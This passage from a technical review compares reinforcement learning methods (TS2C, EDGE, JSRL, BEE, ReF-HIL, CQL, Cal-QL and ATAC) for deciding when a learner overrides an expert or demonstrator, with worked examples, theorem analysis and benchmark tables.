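Here J is expected return, ε is the tolerance and β is the intervention rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 and an intervention rate of 0.2, the possible loss is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 8. If the reward is at most 1 per step, the largest possible return is 100, so a tolerance that looks small at any single step could reduce the return by 8% of that maximum.

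The argument adds up the losses from single steps. The loss is zero when the teacher acts, and the rule keeps it to at most ε when the learner acts. With discounting, an endless run counts as 1 / (1 − γ) = 100 steps, and the learner acts on 80 of them.

This works if β is the discounted share of steps on which the teacher acts. Xue and colleagues instead define β by weighting each intervention by how much the two policies differ in that state, and the factor (1 − β) doesn't follow from that definition. The version of the theorem in their appendix omits the factor, which gives a possible loss of 10.

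The theorem also assumes exact values. If the estimated gap can be wrong by 1, the learner may act when it is really worse by 1.1, and the possible loss rises from 8 to 88. The proof does not use the variance condition. Even with exact values, the guarantee is weak at the settings Xue and colleagues used. They chose thresholds that kept interventions below 5% of steps. With ε₁ = 1.2, the possible loss is at least 114, nearly six times the reward of 20 for reaching the destination.

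They derive a similar bound on accidents during training by subtracting a penalty for each accident from the reward. The bound loosens as the mixture's reward rises above the teacher's, so a car that makes faster progress can crash more often without violating it.

The 2023 experiments used a driving simulator with 100 training scenes and 50 held-out ones. The teachers were policies saved at high, medium and low skill levels. TS2C converged within 200,000 steps with each teacher, and its learner outperformed the weaker ones. Two older methods stayed close to the teacher's level. One, EGPO, intervenes whenever the teacher would be unlikely to choose the learner's action. EGPO did best in a simple pendulum task with a one-dimensional action, probably because the learner only had to adjust the teacher's action slightly.

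Each result is an average over four random seeds. Removing the ensemble or the penalty for interventions hurt performance, but changing the variance threshold made little difference, so these experiments provide little evidence for the uncertainty test itself. Berthelot and colleagues did not include TS2C in their 2026 benchmark, which leaves open how it compares with later methods.

### A random gate on pessimistic scores

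In EDGE, Berthelot and colleagues replace the fixed thresholds with a random choice. They score each action x by its lowest critic score minus a multiple of the range:

S(x) = min − κ · (max − min)

The expert then acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S(*d*) − S(*a*)) / τ))

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. At equal scores p is 0.5. A small τ makes the higher-scoring action almost certain, and a large τ keeps p near 0.5. The agent stores the action it carried out together with the reward that followed, so the learner's policy is free to outgrow the expert's.

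With κ = τ = 1, the scores in state A are 9 − 2 = 7 for *d* and 8 − 6 = 2 for *a*, so the expert acts with probability 0.99. In state B the scores are 6 − 8 = −2 for *d* and 7.2 − 7.6 = −0.4 for *a*, so the expert acts with probability 0.17. The table compares this rule with others, including Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling draws a value for each action from a normal distribution with the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, then takes the action with the higher draw. The soft version of IBRL picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its score.

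| Probability that the expert acts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| IBRL on the ensemble mean | 0 | 0 |
| Soft IBRL on the ensemble mean, temperature 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| TS2C, variance limit 4 | 1 | 1 |
| EDGE, κ = τ = 1 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Only EDGE defers mostly where the critics disagree about which action is better. Thompson sampling gives the same numbers as SPReD-P's imitation weights because both treat the errors in the two scores as independent.

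EDGE's result in B is fragile. If critic 5 raised its score for *a* from 14.8 to 16.8, every critic would still score *a* above the expert's action, and by a larger margin on average. But the range of scores for *a* would grow by 2, S(*a*) would fall to −2.4, and the expert would act with probability 0.60 instead of 0.17. A rule that subtracts the range can therefore lower an action's overall score because one critic scores it higher. A bound on the gap within each critic can have the same problem, but in B this change raises the probability of staying with the expert only because EDGE evaluates each action separately.

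The penalty is also heavier than it looks from κ alone, because the lowest score is already pessimistic. With five critics whose scores are independent and normally distributed, κ = 1 puts S an average of 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. Berthelot and colleagues tuned κ to 4.05 on one task, which under the same assumptions puts S about 5 standard deviations below the mean with two critics and 9 with four.

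### Four tasks and six ways to learn

Berthelot and colleagues compared EDGE with other methods on four simulated tasks, using the same base algorithm, SAC, for all of them:

- Plane3DCircle: an aircraft has to fly in a circle, and a crash ends the run.
- FourTank: two pumps control the levels in four connected tanks.
- GlassFurnace: a controller regulates several slow heating zones.
- CheetahRun: a simulated animal runs, with a fixed rhythmic gait as the expert.

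Three of the methods don't compare scores. Two are versions of JSRL, which hands over control on a schedule. In the curriculum version, the expert starts each run and the learner finishes it, and the expert's part shrinks to nothing during training. In the warm-start version, the expert acts alone for the first part of training and the learner acts alone after that. The third, Residual SAC, adds a bounded correction to the expert's action at every step.

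The table gives returns after a million training steps, averaged over the middle half of 100 runs (50 for CheetahRun). The figures for the controller alone come from a separate measurement with 16 to 20 runs.

| Task | Controller alone | SAC, no expert | Residual SAC | JSRL, warm start | JSRL, curriculum | IBRL | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane3DCircle | 4,766 | −6,099 | 3,211 | 9,651 | 9,291 | 9,536 | 9,409 |
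| FourTank | 246 | 243.1 | 250.4 | 237.2 | 239.0 | 239.4 | 242.7 |
| GlassFurnace | 4,315 | 5,406 | 5,424 | 5,409 | 5,405 | 5,413 | 5,416 |
| CheetahRun | 291 | 666.9 | 738.8 | 773.5 | 817.5 | 813.5 | 751.2 |

An expert helps most where the learner can't get started alone. On the aircraft task, SAC without an expert ended with a score far below zero, while four of the methods that used an expert scored about twice as high as the controller. Residual SAC did worse than the controller there because its bounded correction was too small to fix the controller's faults. EDGE wasn't the best method on any task, and the plain point-estimate rule, IBRL, scored higher than EDGE on two of the four tasks. Berthelot and colleagues present EDGE as a way to test design choices and don't claim it is the best method.

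Berthelot and colleagues base their case against IBRL on FourTank, where it scored 239.7 against 244.0 for SAC with no expert (50 runs of each, one-sided p = 0.031). They attribute this to a "critic blind spot", in which the critic receives no new data on the learner's action wherever the expert's action scores higher. The difference is under 2%, and the same test on GlassFurnace found IBRL slightly ahead of SAC. They then narrowed their claim to experts that reach at least about 90% of SAC's return. Both versions of JSRL did even worse than IBRL on FourTank, although neither compares critic scores to choose actions, so something other than the blind spot may have lowered all three results.

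Berthelot and colleagues also report that no method beat the expert on FourTank or GlassFurnace, where the controllers were already close to what SAC achieves. Their figures support only the weaker claim that access to an expert added little on these two tasks, and they can't tell whether training for longer than a million steps would change that. On GlassFurnace, every method, including SAC without an expert, scored about 25% more than the controller, and none beat SAC by even 1%. On FourTank, only Residual SAC scored higher than the controller, by 4 points, which is well within the error of the controller's measurement. For an operator with a controller like the one on FourTank, they recommend just using the controller.

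### How much the random gate matters

Berthelot and colleagues make two statements about EDGE's gate that appear to conflict. In the main text, removing the random gate costs about 70% of the return on the aircraft task. Elsewhere, the gate adds only a small amount once the scores are pessimistic. A table in their Appendix C reconciles them, with returns after 300,000 steps and 50 runs per variant:

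| Scoring rule | Higher score acts | Random gate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest critic score | 2,293 | 6,109 |
| Lowest score minus κ · range | 5,468 | 6,230 |

The variant behind the 70% figure replaces both the gate and the scoring rule, which lowers the return from 6,230 to 2,293, or 63%. Replacing only the gate lowers it by 12%, and replacing only the scoring rule lowers it by 2%. Either the random gate or the stronger pessimism alone gives nearly the full return, and combining them adds little.

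The variant with neither feature is closest to IBRL. It scored poorly, but in the full comparison IBRL reached 9,536 after a million steps and EDGE reached 9,409. The longer training may have closed the gap. IBRL also had its own tuned settings in that comparison, while the ablation kept the settings that suited EDGE.

Thompson sampling is a random gate too, but it reached only about 4,265 on the aircraft task, against 6,230 for EDGE. Increasing the ensemble to ten critics didn't help, with a score of 4,190. Berthelot and colleagues conclude that too small a spread among the critics wasn't the problem and that pessimism makes the difference. Neither inference is secure, because ten critics that train towards a shared target can agree too closely just as four can, and the random gate reached 6,109 without subtracting any multiple of the range. The gap may also come from how random each gate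 stays when the critics agree. EDGE's temperature for this task was 8.51, which leaves either action a chance of being chosen even then, while Thompson sampling becomes less random as the spread shrinks. On CheetahRun the two were about equal, with 578 for Thompson sampling and 590 for EDGE.

Tuning EDGE requires a simulator. Berthelot and colleagues tried up to 30 settings per method and task and ran each setting 20 times for a million steps, for a total of up to 600 million steps per method and task. The best κ ranged from 0.12 to 4.05 across tasks, and the best τ from 0.17 to 8.51.

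### The starvation problem

An agent that defers whenever it is unsure gathers no evidence about its own action, so it remains unsure and keeps deferring. Suppose that in state A the learner may act only if all five critics favour *a*. If they disagree, the agent carries out *d* and sees only the result of *d*. After a thousand visits the critics agree closely on the value of *d*, but they may still disagree about *a* as much as at the start. If *a* is better, the agent misses the improvement on every visit.

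A point-estimate rule can also keep an agent from ever trying the best action. Hu and colleagues describe how this happens in IBRL when a table stores each value separately. If the best action starts with a lower score than the expert's, the agent doesn't choose it, so its score never changes. With a neural network, the score can still change, because training on one state-action pair also shifts the scores of others. Hu and colleagues think this is why the soft version of IBRL helped when the agent received exact state measurements but wasn't needed when it learned from images.

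Under IBRL, the learner's own training can also end starvation. The learner moves towards actions that the critic scores highly, and it may eventually find one that the critic overrates enough to outscore the expert's. The agent then tries that action and learns its real value. A lower confidence bound blocks this because it lowers the scores of untried actions. The caution that prevents wrongful overrides therefore makes starvation more likely.

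In TS2C, starvation can become permanent. As Xue and colleagues list the algorithm, the ten critics train only during the warm-up, so if they disagree about an action in some state afterwards, the disagreement lasts for the rest of training. The learner can regain control in that state only by proposing a different action, which the penalty for interventions pushes it to do. Since the teacher acts on fewer than 5% of steps, the lost improvements may be few, but the rule provides no way to check.

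### Random gates and deliberate trials

EDGE's random gate is meant to prevent starvation by giving both actions some chance in every state. Berthelot and colleagues prove that if the gap S(*d*) − S(*a*) never exceeds a limit G, the learner acts on at least a fraction 1 / (1 + e^(G/τ)) of visits to each state. In state A the gap is 5, so with τ = 1 the learner acts on about one visit in 150. If *a* is really worse than *d* by 2, these trials lose an average of 0.013 per visit.

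This fraction can be too small to matter. With τ = 0.24, the value tuned for GlassFurnace, and a gap of 5, the learner acts on about one visit in a billion. Berthelot and colleagues expect G to be about as large as the returns on each task, which are in the hundreds or thousands. For gaps of that size, the guarantee is empty unless τ is very large. They suggest recording the largest p during training to check how often the learner acts.

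A gate that draws at random between the expert and the learner at every step also rarely lets the learner complete an improvement that takes many steps. If an overtaking manoeuvre takes ten consecutive steps and the gate gives the learner each step with probability one half, the learner completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. In the other attempts the expert takes at least one of the steps, so the agent learns the value of an interrupted manoeuvre.

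JSRL's schedules avoid this because they give the learner control for long stretches regardless of the critics' estimates. Near the end of its curriculum, the learner acts for the whole run and so experiences the full consequences of its own behaviour. The learner takes control on schedule even where the critics predict with high confidence that it will fail, which does little harm in a simulator but could destroy a real aircraft. In the curriculum version, the learner at least starts with the last part of the task, after the expert has brought it to a good position.

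The warm-start version depends heavily on the expert's quality during the early phase. When Berthelot and colleagues badly mistuned the aircraft's controller, its return fell to −6,590 and EDGE's to −4,745. They interpret this as a failure of warm starts, since the learner is left with bad data and no further help from the expert. But EDGE also scored far below zero, so continued access to a poor expert only limited the damage.

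Residual SAC avoids starvation differently. Every action it takes differs slightly from the expert's, so the agent always learns about nearby alternatives but never about distant ones. Some theoretical agents never try risky actions under their own policy. They leave exploration to a mentor, whom they ask to act with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

### Human corrections as a constraint

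When the expert is a person, the agent can't query them at every step, and the person usually decides when to step in. The learner acts by default, so it gathers plenty of data about its own actions but little about the expert's. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the available corrections to estimate how a person would act in other states, and how consistently.

Their robot uses a fixed vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model proposes a short sequence of actions, which a small learned policy adjusts. A person can take over when the result looks wrong. A separate correction model learns from these takeovers to predict how the person would adjust a given proposal. For each dimension of the action, such as the angle of one joint, it outputs a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ.

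The learner maximises the critic's score, with a mild pull towards the original proposal, under the constraint

(1/D) · Σᵢ ((aᵢ − hᵢ) / σᵢ)² ≤ ε

where D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the learner's action in dimension i, hᵢ is the predicted human action and ε is a fixed limit. Suppose there are two joints with σ of 0.1 and 0.3, and the limit is 1. A departure of 0.2 in the first joint alone gives 2 and breaks the constraint. The same departure in the second joint gives 0.22 and passes. In Zhao and colleagues' phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections did vary about threefold between joints, so the constraint weighted the most consistent joint about nine times as heavily as the least consistent one. A second network learns how strongly to enforce the constraint in each state, raising the strength where the learner violates it.

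BEE responds to uncertainty in the opposite way from TS2C. In TS2C, the teacher takes over when variance is high, because the critics disagree about the learner's action. High variance in BEE means that people correct the robot inconsistently, and the learner gets more freedom to follow its critic. This makes sense if the person's choices vary because several actions work equally well, but less sense if they vary because the task is hard, since the critic may be no more reliable than the person. A person who repeats the same mistake also produces low variance, and the constraint then keeps the learner close to the mistake.

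σ also does not measure the correction model's uncertainty from limited data. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation even near states with few corrections, and with a small dataset it can fit the examples so closely that σ becomes far too small. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues update the model only after a fixed number of new corrections. They acknowledge that its uncertainty estimates are less reliable where corrections are sparse.

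The table compares BEE with two other methods that build on a fixed pretrained model. RLT also learns from human takeovers, but DSRL cannot use them. Success rates are from 60 test attempts per task, after each method had the same amount of robot data.

| Task | Pretrained model alone | DSRL | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0% | 93.3% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0% | 13.3% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
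| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 31.7% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 30.0% | 76.7% | 90.0% |
| Average | 38.8% | 42.1% | 57.5% | 91.2% |

People also took over less often with BEE, on an average of 30.5% of training steps compared with 49.0% for RLT. Part of BEE's lead over RLT comes from faster learning, since RLT reached 96.7% on the charger with about three times as much data. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the separate σᵢ with one limit per state, the robot did equally well on the charger, where the pretrained model was already good, but much worse on the snack packet. This is the most direct evidence that the uncertainty estimate itself helps, though it comes from one task.

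*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a boundary instead of a graded penalty. It learns a score that is high for actions close to what people did in similar states, and the boundary encloses actions that score at least 90% as high as a reference action. Inside it, the learner follows the critic with no pull towards the human action. Outside it, the method replaces the critic's estimate with a value that is always below the reference action's and falls further with distance, so the learner can't drift towards an untried action whose value the critic overestimates.

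The learner may depart further from the human actions when they are more spread out. If they are identical, the boundary of the allowed region lies about 0.46 of the score's smoothing width from the reference action. If they vary, the region is wider, much as BEE's constraint loosens. The learner cannot adopt a better action outside the region until a person happens to demonstrate something close to it. On five real tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and ended between 91.7% and 100%.

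## Conservative Q-learning as a built-in margin for demonstrated actions

An agent with only a fixed dataset has no live expert to defer to, so it needs another safeguard against actions that the critic overrates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (CQL), build one into the critic's training. CQL lowers the scores of actions that the learner is more likely to take than the demonstrator (whoever produced the data) was, and raises the scores of recorded actions. When the agent later compares its own action *a* with the demonstrated action *d*, the scores already include a margin in favour of *d*.

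### How the objective produces the margin

Ordinary training minimises the squared distance between the critic's score and its training target T. CQL adds a term with weight α and minimises

α · (E_μ[Q(s, x)] − E_D[Q(s, x)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s, x) − T(s, x))²]

E_D averages over recorded actions x, and E_μ averages over actions drawn from a distribution μ, which stays close to the learner's current policy. Minimising the first term lowers the scores of actions that are likely under μ and raises those of recorded actions.

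If a table stores each value separately, the solution is exact. Let π_D(x|s) be the share of the records in state s that show action x. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s, x) to zero gives

α · (μ(x|s) − π_D(x|s)) + π_D(x|s) · (Q(s, x) − T(s, x)) = 0

and therefore

Q(s, x) = T(s, x) − α · (μ(x|s) / π_D(x|s) − 1)

Suppose the data contain *d* 90% of the time and *a* 10% of the time, while the learner prefers *a*:

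| Action | Share of the data | Share under μ | Change in one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* | 90% | 20% | +0.78α |
| *a* | 10% | 80% | −7α |

One update raises the estimated value of *d* relative to *a* by 7.8α. If *a* is truly better by 1 and the targets are exact, *a* still leads by 0.22 with α = 0.1. With α = 0.2, *d* leads by 0.56, and the agent misses the improvement. The two estimates are equal at α of about 0.13.

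In practice μ changes during training. In their main variant, Kumar and colleagues give each action a probability that grows exponentially with its current score, so *a* becomes less likely under μ as training lowers its score. If the targets in the example stay fixed and training runs until the scores settle, *a* still leads by 0.44 with α = 0.1 and by 0.07 with α = 0.2, and *d* overtakes it only at α = 0.225. For continuous actions, the algorithm estimates the average over μ from ten random actions and ten actions from the current policy. The change adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm.

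The margin favours matching the demonstrator's action frequencies, which can differ from favouring *d*. If the learner always picks *d*, although the demonstrator chose it only 90% of the time, the formula raises *a* by α and lowers *d* by 0.11α. If the other 10% were mistakes, CQL still gives them some support.

Deductions also add up along a run, because T includes the score of the next state. If *a* leads to states where the learner would keep departing from the data, the deductions there lower the score of *a* too. A manoeuvre that differs from the demonstrator's for ten steps in a row therefore accumulates ten deductions, most of them slightly discounted.

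### Which value the bound covers

People often describe CQL as learning a lower bound on Q-values, but the main theorem covers something narrower. With μ equal to the learner's policy π and no sampling error, it states that in every recorded state

Σ π(x|s) · Q(s, x) ≤ V(s)

where the sum runs over actions and V(s) is the true expected return of following π from s. The bounded quantity is thus the critic's average score over the actions that the learner would take. In one update, training lowers this average by α · χ(s), with

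χ(s) = Σ (π(x|s) − π_D(x|s))² / π_D(x|s)

This distance is never negative, and it is zero only if the learner takes each action exactly as often as it appears in the data. In the example, the distance is 5.4.

The theorem does not bound the score of any single action. In the example, training raises the score of *d* by 0.78α, and would raise it by the full α if the learner never took *d*. A CQL critic's score for a demonstrated action can therefore be too high, which makes it unsuitable as a cautious estimate of what the demonstrator achieves. This error does less harm when the agent only chooses between *d* and *a*, because it favours staying with *d*.

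Kumar and colleagues also analyse a version without the term that raises recorded actions. With a large enough α, every score in that version is a lower bound on the true value. When scores are stored in a table, the omitted term would add α to every recorded action in the state, so leaving it out doesn't change how those actions compare within that update, but it makes all the values lower than they need to be. On three datasets from a hopping robot, the full method underestimated its policy's return by 43, 11 and 7, and the version without the term by 151, 23 and 157. Taking the minimum of 20 critics overestimated the return by between about 2,500 and 885,000. The hopping robot is a hard case for ensembles, as An and colleagues' results show.

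### The same deduction for one record and for a hundred

In the example, the deduction of 7α for *a* depends only on the shares of 80% and 10%. It is the same whether *a* appears once in 10 records or 100 times in 1,000, although a confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality would be a tenth as wide in the second case. The deduction can even be larger for the action with the more certain estimate. An action with 10,000 records out of a million has a share of 1%, so its deduction is 79α, about eleven times that of the action with a single record out of 10.

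CQL therefore measures how far the learner's preferences differ from the demonstrator's habits, not the agent's uncertainty. The two are often correlated, because the agent usually knows little about actions the demonstrator rarely took. But in states A and B of the earlier example, CQL's margin would be the same if the demonstrator chose *d* equally often in both, regardless of how much the critics disagreed in each.

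When the agent has no data on an action, the result depends on whether the data contain the state. If they contain the state but never the action, the squared-error term doesn't constrain the action's score. In a table, the score then falls without limit, so the agent stays with the demonstrator. The theory excludes this case by assuming that every action has some records. If the data don't contain the state, CQL makes no adjustment there, and the choice depends on how the network generalises. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a learned policy may meet unfamiliar states when it acts.

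Sample counts return through α. With finite data the targets are themselves estimates, and the theory assumes that, with high probability, the error for a pair with n records is at most C · R_max / ((1 − γ)√n), where R_max is the largest reward and C depends on the noise and the required confidence. The lower bound survives if the deduction exceeds the error, which requires

α > C · R_max / (1 − γ) · max over s of 1 / (√n(s) · χ(s))

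where n(s) is the number of records in state s. With the shares in the example, a state with 10 records needs an α ten times as large as a state with 1,000. But a single α applies everywhere, so the least-visited state sets it, and well-known states get a larger margin than their evidence calls for. The condition also fails where the learner copies the data exactly, because χ(s) is then zero and no finite α is large enough.

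In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues sketch a version whose deduction is α(μ − π_D)/n, though their experiments use the plain version. The deduction is 0.7α for the action with one record and 0.007α for the action with a hundred. It shrinks as 1/n, while the error shrinks only as 1/√n, so α would have to grow with the data to keep the lower bound. If α grew as √n, the deduction would have the same form as the count-based penalties used in lower confidence bounds.

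"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" sets α in two ways. On Atari games, α was chosen by hand, at 1.0 with 10% of the available data and 4.0 with 1%, so the margin is larger when there is less evidence, as the theory recommends. On simulated robots, the algorithm adjusts α during training, raising it while a soft maximum of the scores exceeds the average score of the recorded actions by more than a budget τ, and otherwise lowering it towards zero. This worked better than a fixed α of 5, and much better on maze tasks. But τ was 5 or 10 depending on the type of task, and the procedure does not tie it to the number of records.

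### What the safe-improvement theorem guarantees

Kumar and colleagues also compare the finished policy with the demonstrator. They first show that, in a table, CQL's policy maximises

Ĵ(π) − α / (1 − γ) · E[χ(s)]

Here Ĵ(π) is the return of π in a model built from the recorded transitions, and the average runs over the states that π visits in that model. Their theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true return of this policy is at least the demonstrator's minus ζ, where

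ζ = 2 · (C_r / (1 − γ) + γ · R_max · C_T / (1 − γ)²) · E[√(|A| / n(s)) · √(χ(s) + 1)] − (Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π_D))

The first term is the sampling error, the possible mismatch between the model and the real environment. C_r and C_T are constants for the errors in the estimated rewards and transition probabilities, and |A| is the number of actions. The term shrinks as the number of records per state increases and grows as the learner moves away from the data. The second term is the learner's improvement over the demonstrator in the model, which is at least α / (1 − γ) · E[χ(s)]. If the second term is larger than the first, ζ is negative and the learner provably beats the demonstrator.

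The numbers are discouraging. Take γ = 0.99, two actions and a largest reward of 1, and set both constants to 1, which is generous. The factor in front of the average is then 20,000. Even for a learner that copies the data exactly, each state needs 80,000 records before the first term falls below 100, the largest possible return. The theorem therefore shows which quantities matter, but an operator could hardly use it to certify a policy. (SPIBB, a method that uses counts to decide where to copy a baseline, has a guarantee that depends on the horizon and the counts in a similar way.)

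The effect of α is easiest to see in a one-step problem. With the same data as before and *a* estimated to be better by 1, the policy that maximises the objective takes *a* with probability 0.1 + 0.045/α, up to a limit of 1:

| α | Probability of taking *a* | Average gain over the demonstrator if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | 100% | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.23 |
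| 1 | 15% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10% | below 0.01 |

If the estimate has the wrong sign and *a* is worse by 1, the last column gives the average loss instead. A large α keeps the loss from both errors small by returning the learner to the demonstrator's action proportions, including taking *a* 10% of the time. As α approaches zero, CQL becomes an ordinary critic, with no protection against overrated actions.

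The theory also requires the policy to change slowly relative to the critic, so Kumar and colleagues gave the policy about a tenth of the critic's learning rate. They extended the lower bound to linear critics and to a simplified model of neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

### Scores that are too low

With a fixed dataset, too much conservatism leads to missed improvements. If the agent then keeps learning by acting, too much conservatism can also lead to wrongful overrides. Suppose CQL scores the learned action at 4 when it is truly worth 11. While exploring, the agent tries an action worth 6. Training moves that action's score towards 6, and once the score passes 4, the policy switches to the worse action.

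*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in a robot learning to pick and place objects from camera images. The CQL policy's success rate dropped as soon as online training began and recovered as the scores rose to the scale of the true returns, which means the agent spent its early experience correcting the critic.

Their remedy is to set a floor. They choose a reference policy, normally the demonstrator, and estimate its value V_ref(s) from the return that followed state s in the recorded run. Then they change one line of CQL, replacing Q(s, x) in the term that pushes scores down with

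max(Q(s, x), V_ref(s))

Training pushes a score down as before while it is above the demonstrator's value. Once the score falls below that value, the maximum of the two no longer depends on it, so training stops pushing it down. If the demonstrator's return in the example was 10, the learned action's score would stay near 10 or above, and an action worth 6 would no longer look attractive.

Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if its average score for the learner's policy is at least V_ref(s). A calibrated critic can be a lower bound on the policy's true value only where that policy is at least as good as the demonstrator's. Where the policy is worse, a calibrated critic overrates it. An agent that can act will discover the error, but an operator who has only the dataset can't treat a score of at least V_ref(s) as evidence that the learner has matched the demonstrator.

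The Cal-QL experiments covered 11 simulated tasks, with six random seeds each, and scored Cal-QL and CQL before and after online training. CQL's average rose from 42 to 71 out of 100, and Cal-QL's from 44 to 90. The difference was largest on a task where a robot hand had to turn a pen, using data from 25 human demonstrations and a policy that imitated them. On that task, CQL fell from 55 to 13 during online training, while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99.

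Cal-QL helps most when the data are narrow, as demonstrations usually are. In one experiment, the data came from a scripted controller that always walked a simulated four-legged robot from the same start to the same goal. CQL's scores were far too low. Its performance dropped when online training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. With a varied dataset, the scores were already high enough that the floor almost never applied, and the two methods performed alike.

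The Cal-QL analysis bounds the cumulative regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over K rounds of online learning. The bound is the smaller of two expressions. The first contains K times the gap between the best policy and the demonstrator, so it is useful only when the demonstrator is close to optimal. The second does not depend on that gap and is no worse than the bound for an earlier method that uses offline data without conservatism or calibration. When the demonstrator is poor, Cal-QL therefore loses its advantage over the earlier method, but the second expression still bounds its regret.

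### Pessimism about the difference

Cal-QL uses the demonstrator's value as a floor under the learner's score. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, go further and apply pessimism directly to the difference between the two. Their method, ATAC, trains the critic and the policy against each other:

1. The critic f moves to make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the data. It minimises E_D[f(s, π) − f(s, x)] + β · (its training error), where f(s, π) is its average score for the learner's actions and x is the recorded action.
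2. The policy moves to increase the same difference, f(s, π) − f(s, x), under the current critic.

The critic learns 1,000 times as fast as the policy, so it nearly converges to its worst case before the policy changes much. The training error, weighted by β, keeps the critic consistent with the recorded rewards. Cheng and colleagues call this relative pessimism, whereas absolute pessimism minimises only the learner's estimated value.

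State C from the earlier comparison of confidence bounds shows how absolute and relative pessimism differ. Suppose only two value functions fit the data. One gives 7 for *d* and 8.5 for *a*, and the other gives 13 for *d* and 9.5 for *a*. Absolute pessimism compares the lowest value of each action, 7 for *d* and 8.5 for *a*, and chooses *a*. Relative pessimism compares each action's worst-case difference from *d*, which is 9.5 − 13 = −3.5 for *a* and always 0 for *d*, so it chooses *d*. With the five critics of states A and B as the plausible value functions, the worst-case difference for *a* is −2 in A and +0.8 in B, so ATAC's criterion chooses *d* in A and *a* in B. The closely related difference rule also departs from *d* in B but not in A or C.

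The proof that the learner is no worse than the demonstrator takes three steps, ignoring sampling error:

- The learner's true advantage over the demonstrator is proportional to E_D[Q(s, π) − Q(s, x)], where Q is the true value function of π.
- The true Q has zero training error, and the critic is free to choose it. Since the critic minimises, the difference it settles on is never above the true one.
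- If the policy copies the data, the difference is zero under every critic. The policy maximises, so it ends at zero or higher, and its true advantage can't be negative.

This holds for every β ≥ 0. At β = 0 the critic can ignore the rewards, and the policy must match the data to avoid looking worse under some critic, so ATAC becomes a form of imitation. With N records, the possible shortfall against the demonstrator is of order √(1/N) + β/N, plus an error from imperfect optimisation, so the guarantee holds as long as β grows more slowly than N. To compete with the best policy that the data cover, β should grow as N^(2/3), which meets this condition.

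The safe settings of the two methods are therefore at opposite ends of the scale. CQL approaches imitation as α grows and loses its protection if α is too small, whereas ATAC imitates at β = 0. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an operator could start there, raise β gradually and test each policy in the real system without expecting it to perform worse than the demonstrator. On one dataset from the hopping robot, ATAC beat the demonstrator for β from 0.01 to 10, whereas the version with absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range.

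The guarantee depends on the strong assumptions that the critic can represent the true value function of every policy the learner might adopt and that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. The difference is also an average over the recorded states, so the guarantee applies only to the policy's overall return. The learner can still wrongly override the demonstrator in individual states.

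### Conservative critics against cloning

A critic may not be worth adding if the data come from a near-expert. The theory of lower confidence bounds gives a pessimistic agent about the same rate as imitation on such data. Kumar and colleagues (2020) also found similar scores on expert data for two of three simulated robots. Behaviour cloning scored 107.0, 109.0 and 125.7 (100 is about expert level), and CQL scored 104.8, 109.9 and 153.9. But on data that mixed expert and random behaviour, cloning scored between 0.7 and 10.1, and CQL between 91 and 111.

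Cheng and colleagues report scores for a robot hand with expert data:

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | CQL | ATAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | 105.7 | 85.1 | 107.0 | 136.2 |
| Hammering a nail | 96.3 | 125.6 | 86.7 | 126.9 |
| Opening a door | 100.5 | 34.9 | 101.5 | 99.3 |
| Moving a ball | 101.6 | 101.3 | 95.0 | 99.4 |

Neither cloning nor CQL consistently outperforms the other, and CQL scored below the demonstrator on two of the four tasks. ATAC was never much worse than the demonstrator and was clearly better on two tasks. However, Cheng and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, and took the other methods' scores from earlier papers.

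Human demonstrations gave much worse results. On the pen task, the demonstrators scored 207.8, while cloning scored 34.4, CQL 37.5 and ATAC 53.1. On the ball task, the demonstrators scored 86.1 and none of the three methods reached 1. Kumar and colleagues had presented CQL as the only method to beat cloning on such tasks. It did so on most of them, but cloning itself performed very poorly. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the learner's policies could not represent what the demonstrators did, which would break the second assumption of their guarantee.

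Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, identified properties of environments in which offline reinforcement learning outperforms cloning even when all the data come from an expert. They also showed that a policy trained on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can beat a clone of the expert, especially on long tasks. In experiments with robots, mazes and Atari games, they found significant advantages for offline reinforcement learning when rewards were sparse or the data noisy.

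More recent results concern how much conservatism to use. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change the conservative critic's training target. The usual target follows the recorded run for one step and then relies on the critic's estimate. Theirs also mixes in targets that follow the run for longer, so the learned values are closer to the demonstrator's and depend less on the critic's estimates for other actions. Kim and Oh report less excessive pessimism, returns at least as high as the demonstrator's, and consistently better scores than one-step methods on D4RL, a standard set of offline benchmarks. They present combining these guarantees with near-optimal performance as new for conservative methods, although ATAC already had guarantees against both the demonstrator and the best policy that the data cover.

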